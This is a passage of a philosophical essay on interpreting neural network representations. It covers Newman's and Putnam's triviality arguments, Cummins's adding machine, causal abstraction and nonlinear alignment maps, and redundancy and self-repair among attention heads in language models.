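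Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such representations the J-space and argue that it works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. On that theory, most processing is automatic, and only a small part of what the brain represents is available for many purposes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this part as what a person can report, control and use in deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, leading proponents of the theory, place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They exchanged questions and answers with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to them, so their commentary isn't a wholly independent check on the findings.

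This is close to functional role semantics in practice, because a state gets its label from what it leads to. But like labels based on inputs, the lens would probably miss Smith's hypothetical loop counter, since no particular output word corresponds to "third repetition". Averaging over contexts can also hide a role. A direction that marks negation might raise the score for "yes" after one question and lower it by the same amount after another. Its average effect on that word would be zero, even though it changed the score both times.

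A state's tendency to make the model output "horse" is only the output half of its role. The state might have this tendency because the text is about a horse, or because the model is about to complete the proverb "You can lead a horse to water." To tell these cases apart, we would have to find out what produces the state.

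## Does the best fit pick out a single interpretation?

In the rain example, where it rained on 30 days out of 100 and the ground was wet on 40, the rule *if a, then b* fitted better when *a* meant rain and *b* meant wet ground than when we swapped them. But we compared only those two interpretations. The rule fits just as well if *a* means something that never happens, or if both tokens mean rain, since "if it rains, it rains" can't be false.

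We could remove these readings by counting how often each token is on. Suppose *a* is on for 30 of the 100 days and *b* for 40. Something that never happens is then a bad reading of *a*, and rain is a bad reading of *b*, because it rained on only 30 days. But any 30 days will do for *a* as long as they fall within the 40 that we choose for *b*. For instance, *a* could mean that the day is one of the first 30 in the record, and *b* that it is one of the first 40. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the number of pairs that pass is

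C(100, 40) × C(40, 30) ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁷

and rain with wet ground is only one of them.

We could also record which days each token was on, and require what it stands for to be true on exactly those days. That leaves one set of days for each token, but it brings back covariation and its difficulties. If the system mistakes a neighbour's hose for rain on one dry day, requiring an exact match excludes *rain* and favours *rain or hose*, which is the disjunction problem again. Tolerating one or two mismatches would allow *rain* again, but also every reading that differs from it by a day or two. And if water ran in the gutters on exactly the days when it rained, *a* could still mean either.

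### A structure that anything can have

More rules would remove some of the rival readings, but in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman gave a general reason why structure alone can't remove them all. He was replying to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In Russell's view, we can know that the things behind our experiences stand in relations that form a certain pattern, but not what those relations are. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) treats this position as the beginning of structural realism.

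1. A structure is a pattern of links among places. For example, a first place might be linked to a second, and the second to a third.
2. Take any collection that has as many things as the structure has places, and assign one thing to each place.
3. Let R be the relation that holds between two things whenever the structure links their places. Logicians count any set of pairs as a relation, so R exists.
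4. The things, as related by R, have the structure.

Saying that some relation or other gives the world this structure therefore means only that the world contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

The objection applies to tokens in a network. Suppose a network has three tokens, and the first activates the second, which activates the third. We read them as *mane*, *horse* and *saddle*. Someone else reads them as a teapot, the Moon and Oslo, and defines a relation that holds only between the teapot and the Moon and between the Moon and Oslo. The network's activations match this relation perfectly. If an interpretation may use any relation at all, a perfect match shows only that there are at least three things outside the network.

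In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam used a similar construction to argue against the idea that a theory could pass every test we might set and still be false. His *model-theoretic argument* relies on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which collections of things make a set of sentences true.

1. Suppose we have an ideal theory, which is consistent and agrees with everything anyone will ever observe.
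2. Every consistent theory of the standard logical kind has a *model*, meaning a collection of items and an assignment of the theory's terms to those items that makes all its sentences true. If it has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size.
3. Choose a model with as many items as the world has things, and pair the items with the things one to one.
4. Let each term refer to whatever things are paired with the items it had in the model. The whole theory is now true of the world.

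Some interpretation was bound to make the theory true, so finding one that does can't show that it is the right one.

A smaller example shows how the reshuffling works. Suppose a system accepts the sentence "Rex is a horse", and Rex is one. We can pair Rex with the Moon and everything else with itself, then reinterpret each name as referring to the partner of what it referred to before, and each predicate as applying to the partners of what it applied to before. "Rex" now refers to the Moon, and "horse" applies to the Moon and to all the horses except Rex, so the sentence is still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, and the same holds for any other way of pairing things off, so we could not use any pattern of accepted sentences or rules to distinguish the interpretations.

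The natural reply is that "horse" refers to horses because horses cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" in it like any other word. David Lewis objected that the reply requires an actual causal connection, not another sentence about causation. Lewis seems right, and his point is even clearer for networks than for people. When researchers require a horse pattern to have some connection with horses, their requirement isn't a sentence inside the network that someone could reinterpret. But needing this requirement means that fit alone isn't enough to pick out a single interpretation.

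### Fives, tens and Richard Nixon

Cummins saw the same problem in the adding machine. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he writes that addition has the same structure as the function 2π(x + y), so if we can read the machine as computing one, we can also read it as computing the other. If someone enters 2 and 3 and the display shows "5", we can read the display as 10π, the circumference of a circle with a radius of 5. Cummins denies that the machine computes circumferences, because it only adds, and we multiply by 2π when we interpret the display.

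Cummins excludes such readings by demanding *direct* interpretations, though he can't define directness. Requiring the interpreter to pay attention to the display doesn't help, because a cheat could calculate the products himself and look at the display only to check whether it shows "5", in which case he would declare that there is no answer. Cummins leaves it to others to supply a definition or to show that his theory fails without one.

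Even a good definition of directness would probably leave more than one reading. Suppose every numeral on our adding machine stands for twice its usual number, so that "2" is four, "3" is six and "5" is ten. The machine still adds correctly, since 4 + 6 = 10, and doubling is about as trivial as an interpretation can be. The machine's role therefore doesn't settle whether "5" means five or ten. It would if the machine also multiplied. Multiplying "2" by "3" would display "6", which the doubled reading takes as twelve, but 4 × 6 is 24. A richer role can therefore exclude readings that a simpler one allows.

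But this works only if we insist that the second function is multiplication. Someone who wants to keep the doubled reading can say that the machine computes half the product instead, since half of 24 is 12. Cummins gives a more extreme example, a function exactly like addition except that Richard Nixon replaces five. Two plus three is then Nixon, and Nixon plus one is six. The machine simulates this function perfectly if we read "5" as Nixon.

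Directness can't exclude the Nixon reading, because that reading is as simple as the usual one in every case but one. The fault is in the function that the reading has the system simulate. As Cummins says, "5" doesn't track Nixon through anything that happens to him, and only made-up rules connect him to the other numbers. Cummins admits that he also has no general account of which functions are improper targets. His theory therefore needs two limits that it doesn't supply, one on interpretations and one on the functions a system may count as simulating.

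Cummins thinks that extra interpretations do no harm. Any system that simulates one function also simulates many others. For instance, if we gave every expression a code number, the system would also simulate the function from the code numbers of its inputs to those of its outputs. But a state represents something only relative to a function, and we explain the adding machine's success at sums by showing that it simulates addition. This explanation is just as good if the machine also simulates other functions that don't interest us. Cummins even doubts that use or a history of selection could single out one interpretation, because a robot would be equally good at picking up rubbish whether we read its states as standing for numbers or for rubbish.

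This is a good answer for someone who has already chosen the target. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, describes a similar position in the philosophy of science, on which resemblance makes a model only a potential representation of many things, and a user or some causal mechanism picks out one of them. An engineer with an adding machine has already picked out addition, but interpretability researchers often don't know the target and hope to learn it from the network. If they want to know whether a network looks for horses or source tags, it doesn't help to learn that the horse pattern represents horses relative to one function and tags relative to another. The reply also assumes that the rival readings have different targets, so it doesn't address rival accounts of how a system reaches the same target.

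### Natural properties

Lewis's answer to Putnam provides the limit on targets that Cummins's account lacked. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Having a certain electric charge is a natural property, while being either a teapot or the Moon is not. If two interpretations fit equally well, the better one assigns the more natural properties and relations. This answers Newman, because a relation is no longer just any set of pairs, and it excludes Nixon and the teapot. It also favours rain over a random selection of 30 days, since rainy days have something in common.

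Naturalness is hard to measure for anything as complicated as rain. Lewis took the properties of fundamental physics to be perfectly natural, and suggested that other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them from these. But a definition of rain in terms of particles would be enormous, whereas defining the first 30 days takes only a date and some counting. The wrong interpretation might therefore count as more natural if we judge by the length of the definition. We could instead call a property natural if it takes part in many regularities. Rain wets the ground, fills gutters and leads people to cancel picnics, while little depends on whether a day is one of the first 30. This test gives better results, but it is of little use in domains like clothing, where Cummins found no laws.

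A preference for natural properties could also mislead us about networks. Being a horse is a much more natural property than being a photograph with a source tag, yet the classifier described at the beginning used the tag. If we weighted naturalness heavily, we would interpret its tag detector as a horse detector and miss the fault. It seems safer to use naturalness only to break ties, after we have done all the experiments that could distinguish between the interpretations. Even then, naturalness would not rule out the doubled interpretation of the adding machine, since ten is no less natural than five.

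### Rocks, dials and separate parts

Newman's and Putnam's arguments concern what a system's tokens stand for, but a related argument concerns which tokens and rules the system has. Suppose a formal system alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we define A as the first or third physical state and B as the second or fourth, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Putnam argued along these lines that every ordinary object implements every finite formal system that takes no inputs. Philosophers call this a *triviality argument* because, if it were sound, we would learn nothing about a brain or a network by finding out that it runs a particular program.

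Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a physical system implements a computation only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. If the computation's rule is that A leads to B, the rock must go from A to B whenever it is in A. The warming rock does not meet this requirement, because a cloud would have interrupted the sequence. Chalmers granted that the requirement is too weak by itself, since a device with only a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any system without inputs.

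He therefore added a requirement about parts. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, each state of the formal system is a list of values, and the physical system must divide into corresponding parts that affect one another as the rules specify. A program with ten on-off variables has 1,024 possible states, and an implementation needs ten parts that would behave correctly from every one of them, which a computer has but a rock doesn't.

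We can use this requirement to determine which program a system runs, but the program's tokens can still be interpreted in several ways. Requiring the outside facts to hold in other circumstances too does not help us choose between these interpretations. The rule "if it is one of the first 30 days, it is one of the first 40" could not have been false, so it passes a stricter test than "if it rains, the ground gets wet", which would be false if an awning covered the ground.

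Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's requirement precise, and one of their examples shows how much depends on what counts as a part. They use a logic circuit, but we can imagine a device that takes four cards as input. It determines whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then turns on a light if the two answers are the same. One design has a part for each answer and combines the answers. In a second design, one part, D₁, records whether the first two cards match, while another, D₂, computes the final result directly from all four cards, and the light copies D₂.

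Nothing in the second design seems to record whether the last two cards match. But we can define a new variable that is on whenever D₁ and D₂ agree:

| First two match (D₁) | Light should be on (D₂) | D₁ and D₂ agree | Last two match |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so the new variable equals the missing answer in every case. Geiger and colleagues show that if we describe the second design using this variable instead of D₂, it becomes exactly the first design, even under interventions. We can change only the new variable by changing D₂ and keeping D₁ fixed.

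The second design represents whether the last two cards match if any redescription can count as a vehicle, but not if only physical parts can. We can't just insist on physical parts for neural networks, because their vehicles seem to be directions across many units, and a direction is itself a redescription. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax conditions on the mapping may allow too many claims about representation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise observes that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one.

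### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of one network pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network, with two inputs, two middle layers of three units each and one output, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it might check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

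Méloux's group first searched for sub-networks that could do the whole task by themselves and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a sub-network as a logical step, such as *and* or *or*, that fit its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per sub-network, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from an algorithm and searched the whole network for units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms on their list and found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each of the two.

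Many of these explanations probably conflict less than one would think from the totals. A sub-network that can compute "exclusive or" when researchers delete everything else may not be what produces the answer in the intact network. Explanations also count as different if they put the same algorithm in different units, and we would expect to find such explanations if several units did the same job. But the matches for two algorithms are harder to explain away, because they come from interventions on the intact network. Cummins's reply doesn't help with them, since both algorithms compute the same function.

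The number of possible interpretations rose steeply with network size. As the middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of readings based on sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches based on algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. But networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four functions. This fits the case of the adding machine that also multiplies, where the second task excluded the doubled reading.

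All these networks were tiny, because counting every possibility is not feasible in larger ones. The network closest to a realistic case distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that could each perform those layers' part of the computation. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

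They also consider whether having several explanations matters. It may not if we want only to predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but predict the same motions. This view is reasonable when the explanations agree about the effects of anything we might do to the network. It is less reasonable when they agree only on tested inputs, because an explanation that is wrong about the mechanism may fail on a new input.

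### Maps that do the network's work

In the search for matching algorithms, each variable had to correspond to a group of units. Researchers who study larger networks usually loosen this requirement by using an alignment map to recode a layer's activations. They make the swap in the recoded version and convert the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

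The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. To see roughly why these are enough, suppose we want to show that a network follows an algorithm with one intermediate variable. Since each activation comes from only one input, a map can assign it the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. A swap then combines one input's value for the variable with the remaining information about another input. The algorithm gives a definite output for this combination, and some activation makes the later layers produce that output, so the map only has to send the combination to that activation. Such a map is the enormous table of answers that worried Cummins, with activations in place of displays.

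Sutter's group trained maps on real networks, since a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. In one experiment, small language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. A linear map gave a close match only for a fully trained model, but an eight-layer network used as the map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training began.

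At that point the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network solves the task. In their abstract, Sutter and colleagues report 100% interchange intervention accuracy for untrained language models. Nobody would say random weights represent who gave the mango to whom, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

The trained maps had limits. In a separate task, comparing pairs of vectors, Sutter's group tried an algorithm that copies its first input and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because the maps were too small. A map trained for the mango task also had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. It had apparently learned about the names in its training, not the order of giver and receiver in general.

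### Are the limits on the map principled?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already did. Sutter's group found the results with linear maps more believable because accuracy rose as the model learned the task, but they admitted that they couldn't justify this preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can do part of the task itself. Researchers had argued for years, without agreeing, about how powerful a probe should be, and alignment maps raise the same question.

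Requiring the map to be linear is partly justified, because the next layer can read what lies along a direction in one step, and a variable that only an eight-layer decoder can extract may be out of reach for the rest of the network. But this reasoning supports making the map no more powerful than the layers that follow, which is how Yetman tests whether a network could exploit information. Linearity is a convenient substitute for that better limit, but it sometimes excludes the right answer, since a network with many layers left might well use something that no linear map can find. The months on a circle are a mild example.

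Linear maps can also support wrong interpretations. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that they can find variables that a network doesn't use. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers might follow the school method of adding in columns and carrying. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model uses this method, copying the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

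Now imagine a model in which this prediction comes true even though it doesn't use the method. One of its units is 5 when there is a carry and −5 when there isn't, but no later layer reads this unit. Another unit stays at 0 on all normal sums. If something pushed it below −1, the answer would fall by 10, and if something pushed it above 1, the answer would rise by 10. The states for our two sums are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Suppose an alignment map picks out the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between the two units. The sums measure 3 and −3 along it, so the swap adds −6 times the direction to the first state:

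(5, 0) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −4.8)

The second unit is now below −1, so the answer drops from 91 to 81. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39, as the method also predicts. Swaps between two sums that both carry, or between two that don't, change nothing. The map achieves perfect accuracy by connecting the first unit's causes to the second unit's effects, even though in normal operation the first unit affects nothing and the second never changes.

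*Parasite Features* reports something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of such sums right. Maps that only rotate the activations had failed to find a carry variable, but a map that could also apply a general linear transformation to two of the rotated dimensions found one that worked well under interventions. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that it hardly needed them for addition, though a small drop after ablation isn't conclusive. Stronger evidence is that the same kind of map could make the carry information change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible way of carrying would do. The paper also proves that linear maps can produce such false variables under fairly general conditions, and rotations under stricter ones. Its authors include all four from the 2025 paper, so it extends their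 criticism but isn't an independent check.

For a role theorist, the causes and effects that make up a role must belong to the same state when the network runs by itself. The false carry variable violates this because one direction supplies its causes and another its effects, and only the intervention joins them. To check for this, the researchers moved the activations around the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed at each point. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, but the two directions could coincide for a genuine variable, which tracked whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural.

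This comes close to what Cummins wanted from directness, since the system has to make the connection and the interpreter may only report it. Simplicity is a weaker limit. It counts against an eight-layer map and against reading an adding machine as a multiplier, but how simple something is depends partly on the language we describe it in. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest sub-networks didn't single out one explanation, and they doubted that one extra unit was a good reason to reject a very different explanation.

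Testing an interpretation on new kinds of input is better justified, because a role covers what a state would do in circumstances that haven't come up. The map for the mango task failed this test when the names changed. New examples of a familiar kind are not enough, since Sutter's group also found maps that did well on those. Another useful check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

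These tests rule out interpretations that themselves perform the computation they attribute to the network, but they don't decide between interpretations that attribute the same computation and differ only in what the network's states represent. For example, an adding machine would pass all the tests whether each numeral stood for its usual value or for twice that value, with "5" meaning ten.

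## What do components represent when several do the same job?

A network can have several components that seem to represent the same thing, none of which seems to matter when we test it alone. Suppose the image classifier has a second horse pattern. Both patterns might appear whenever a picture shows a horse, and the later layers might use both. The second pattern might instead be a backup that affects the answer only when the first is missing. Or it might be an unused copy, which a probe would find because it tracks horses well, even though no later layer uses it. A single component can also have several roles. For example, one pattern might help the classifier recognise horses in some pictures and rule out lorries in others.

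| Component | In normal running | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it after its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of an active pair, either of which is enough | Later layers read it | None | The behaviour fails |
| A backup | It has little or no effect | Little or none | The behaviour fails |
| An unused copy | It is active, but nothing reads it | None | None |
| A component with several roles | It helps with several tasks | Several tasks may suffer | Depends on the task |

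Researchers usually remove one component at a time, which gives nearly the same result whether that component is one of an active pair, a backup or an unused copy.

### Removing one part at a time

Suppose an output is on as long as component A or component B is on, and both are on. If we remove either one, the output stays on because of the other. Testing them one at a time, we would conclude that neither matters, but if we remove both, the output goes off.

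Redundancy can also cause a search for a *circuit*, a set of components that carries out a task, to miss some of them. Many searches go through a network's components and delete each one whose loss makes no difference. If A and B do the same job, the search deletes whichever it reaches first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit still does the whole task, so checking its performance won't reveal that a component is missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies such incomplete circuits as one reason searches give different results on different runs.

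Chen's group compares removal with the reverse experiment. In the reverse experiment, researchers run the network on an altered input that lacks the relevant information, then restore one activation from the normal run. The two experiments are useful for finding different things. In the table below, A and B are each 1 in the normal run and 0 in the altered one.

| How the parts combine | Normal output | Output without A | Output without A and B | Output with only A restored |
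|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plus B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When either part is enough, removing A leaves the output at 1, but restoring A when both parts are missing raises it from 0 to 1. When both parts are necessary, removing A lowers the output to 0, but restoring A alone has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both experiments and sort connections by which experiment detects them. They report that "or" arrangements in language models typically join backup routes for the same function, while "and" arrangements often join routes for different functions that the task requires.

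Restoring activations works for two components that are both always active. It would miss a completely silent backup, because the backup's activation in the normal run is zero, and restoring a zero changes nothing.

### Heads that make up for one another

In language models, a component's contribution often depends on what earlier components have done. Suppose one attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If we remove the first head, the later one's contribution rises to 2.0, so the total falls by only 0.5. If we remove only the later head, the total also falls by 0.5, because the first head has already run and its output stays the same. These removals make the two heads look equally important, though the first normally contributes four times as much as the second. Removing both lowers the total by 2.5, which is more than the 1.0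 we get by adding the two separate drops.

Researchers call this *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the score with the change in the removed head's *direct effect*, which is what the head's own output adds to the score:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

In our example this is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, which is exactly the increase in the later head's contribution.

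In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The model has to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Three heads, which they called *name movers*, do most of the last step by copying "Mary" to the output. The researchers removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name.

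Wang and colleagues labelled the eight most influential of these heads *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured John. The researchers guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

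That explanation can't be complete, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's contribution at a time by swapping in its output from other prompts. When they removed one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers also compensated in a different way. They normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring answer, but they lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the loss, close to the 75% in our example.

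Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads while models read ordinary text, including a million tokens (pieces of text) for one model. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head sometimes raised the score. Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales a model's activations by dividing them by their overall size. Suppose the remaining components contribute 8.0 to a score and removing a head shrinks the overall size by 4%. Dividing by 0.96 turns 8.0 into 8.33, so the model recovers 0.33 without any component taking over the missing head's job. This part of the repair therefore gives a role theorist no reason to assign new content to any component.

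### Are the backups really silent?

*Conditional co-ablation*, a method for finding backups, removes the known heads first and then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compute roughly

growth = effect of removing a head after the known heads − effect of removing it alone

For the later head in our example, this is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. An unused copy would score zero, since nothing reads it in either condition.

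Gong's group returned to GPT-2 small and measured the same gap between right and wrong names, which was 2.57 on their sentences. Removing the three name movers reduced it by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers ranked the other 141 heads by growth, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen head of another kind about 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Ranking by growth had an advantage, because Wang's group had also identified the backups by their influence after removing the name movers. But it did no better than chance when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it seems to find heads that compensate for the name movers in particular.

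A backup component that has no effect on the intact model's output can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Suppose units S, B and N all have an activation of 1. The output is either S or half of B, whichever is larger, and N never affects it. The output is therefore 1, and removing B or changing it slightly makes no more difference than doing the same to N. Once S is removed, the output is 0.5 and depends entirely on B. To tell B from N, we would have to examine their connections or remove S.

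Whether real backups are silent is another matter. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that removing a component doesn't switch its backups on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two units in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these core units, they moved their activation in steps from its normal value to the value it had on an opposite statement, identical except for the fact it asserted. On their scale, λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution of another unit then roughly followed a straight line:

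contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core's signal and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal.

A unit whose own contribution is 0 and whose γ is −1 subtracts 1 from the score in the normal run, contributes nothing when λ is 0, and adds 1 when λ is −1. It follows the same rule throughout, and at λ = 0 it has only stopped offsetting the core. But if we compared only the normal run with the run at λ = 0, the unit would seem to have switched on and raised the score. If it had really switched on, a plot of its contribution against λ would be flat with a jump.

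Of the 81 units and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at two intermediate values of λ fairly well, so the responses are smooth, though other smooth curves might fit too. Ahmad and colleagues looked mainly at a single task and picked candidates whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold in general. In GPT-2 small, however, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven slopes were negative.

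This picture seems more plausible than silent backups, at least for GPT-2 small. Half of the backup name movers already resembled name movers in the intact model, and rankings based on that model found the backups more often than chance. Gong and colleagues' term *dormant* describes their proof better than the heads.

Components often oppose each other even when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's activations on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, and interventions showed that the later layer's correction depended on the strength of the earlier contribution. If one layer adds 10 units of something and the next takes 4 away, removing the first layer lowers the total by only 6, though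 neither layer is a backup for the other. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so correction between layers can't explain its backup name movers.

Not every ability has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that handle animacy, the difference between living and non-living things. After researchers removed the circuit they found in each of four models, the same search found no other compact circuit that worked, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. Redundancy can also be temporary. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads in a very small language model. Both attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. Early in training, removing both heads did far more damage than removing either one, but by the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

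### Does a silent backup represent anything?

Suppose a backup really is silent. If a component's role consists only of its actual effects, the backup has no role and therefore no content. If a component's role includes what it would do in other circumstances, the backup can have both. Role theorists have good reason to prefer the second view, since Block defines roles this way and Chalmers needs the same idea to explain why a rock doesn't run programs. We also talk about ordinary machines this way when we say that a hospital's standby generator is there to supply power, even in a year without a power cut.

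But we can't count everything a component would do in any possible circumstances. The false carry variable in the previous section relied on a unit that stayed at 0 on all normal sums. Changing that unit would have changed the answer, but this doesn't give it a content, because only the researchers' intervention could change it. When we remove the name movers, by contrast, we don't touch the backups. The names in the sentence drive them through the network's own weights, and they pass on the name they attend to, so the causes and effects belong to the same component. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, milder versions of this also happen in ordinary use, because the strength of the signal a backup responds to varies from one input to the next.

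Researchers can sometimes read such a disposition directly from the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents a method that scores how strongly a head's weights would make it copy names, without running the model on any text. The method identified all three name movers in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, it found 31 name-copying heads besides those an earlier circuit study had labelled, which suggests that many heads there could copy a name under the right conditions. To act as a backup, though, a head also needs the rest of the model to direct it to the right name at the right time.

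We should also distinguish what a head can do from what it represents at a given moment. The vehicle of content is the head's output, so while a backup head's output is zero, the network doesn't have a second representation of Mary. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit an answer to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the components that would compensate for that layer's loss. By the same reasoning, the credit on a given run belongs to the layer that produced the answer.

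The zero doesn't mean that the answer isn't Mary, either. The later head adds 2.0 when the first head adds nothing and 0.5 when the first head adds 2.0. On this evidence, its output is better read as how much more support "Mary" needs than as how likely Mary is. If so, its content is partly about the network's state rather than about the people in the sentence. McGrath's group similarly suspect that some units in the late layers that push scores down may have no clear meaning in terms of the model's input, because they respond to its internal computations.

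### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Two components with the same role should have the same content, just as "gorse" and "furze" mean the same thing to anyone who uses them interchangeably. But two terms can stand for the same thing and still have different roles. The ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Someone who doesn't know they are the same planet could accept "Hesperus is visible tonight" and reject "Phosphorus is visible tonight", so the names have different roles by Field's test.

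If content is simply role, two names for Venus that are used differently have different contents. If we instead assign each name to the outside thing that best fits its use, both stand for Venus. These answers are compatible if we distinguish what a term stands for from how it presents that thing. The distinction matters for redundancy because "doing the same job" usually means only having the same effects. Suppose one pattern in a network responds to the shape of a horse and another responds to the word "horse" in a caption. Both raise the score for the label "horse", and each can do so without the other. They are redundant on most captioned pictures of horses, but a photograph of an empty stable with a sign reading "horse" would activate only the second.

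An experiment that measures only the final label would make the shape pattern and the caption pattern look like synonyms, such as "gorse" and "furze". Varying the picture as well would show that they are more like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. When someone learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, they start to apply what they know under one name to the other. The corresponding question for a network is whether both patterns lead to the same inferences in its later layers. If the shape pattern also makes the network more likely to predict a saddle, and the caption pattern doesn't, the network has two ways of representing horses that are only partly connected.

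Role theories of content have to say how similar two roles must be to count as one. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes an expression's meaning to be its role in the complete system of expressions. If we tolerated no differences in role, components of a network could almost never share content. Even a perfect backup differs in role from the component it backs up, because it responds to the loss of that earlier component, which can't respond to the loss of the backup. Role theorists already need to tolerate small differences when a network trains for one more day, and the same tolerance would help here. Which differences we can ignore depends on the content we are testing for. The order of two heads hardly matters to whether they both copy the name "Mary", but it matters a lot if we want to read the later one as a measure of missing support.

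### Parts, groups and the vector they share

One way to deal with redundancy is to assign content to the role, whatever fills it, much as a president's powers belong to the office. This captures what stays the same when one head replaces another. But a role can't be a vehicle, because a vehicle has to exist in the network and cause things, so this view doesn't identify which part of the network has the content.

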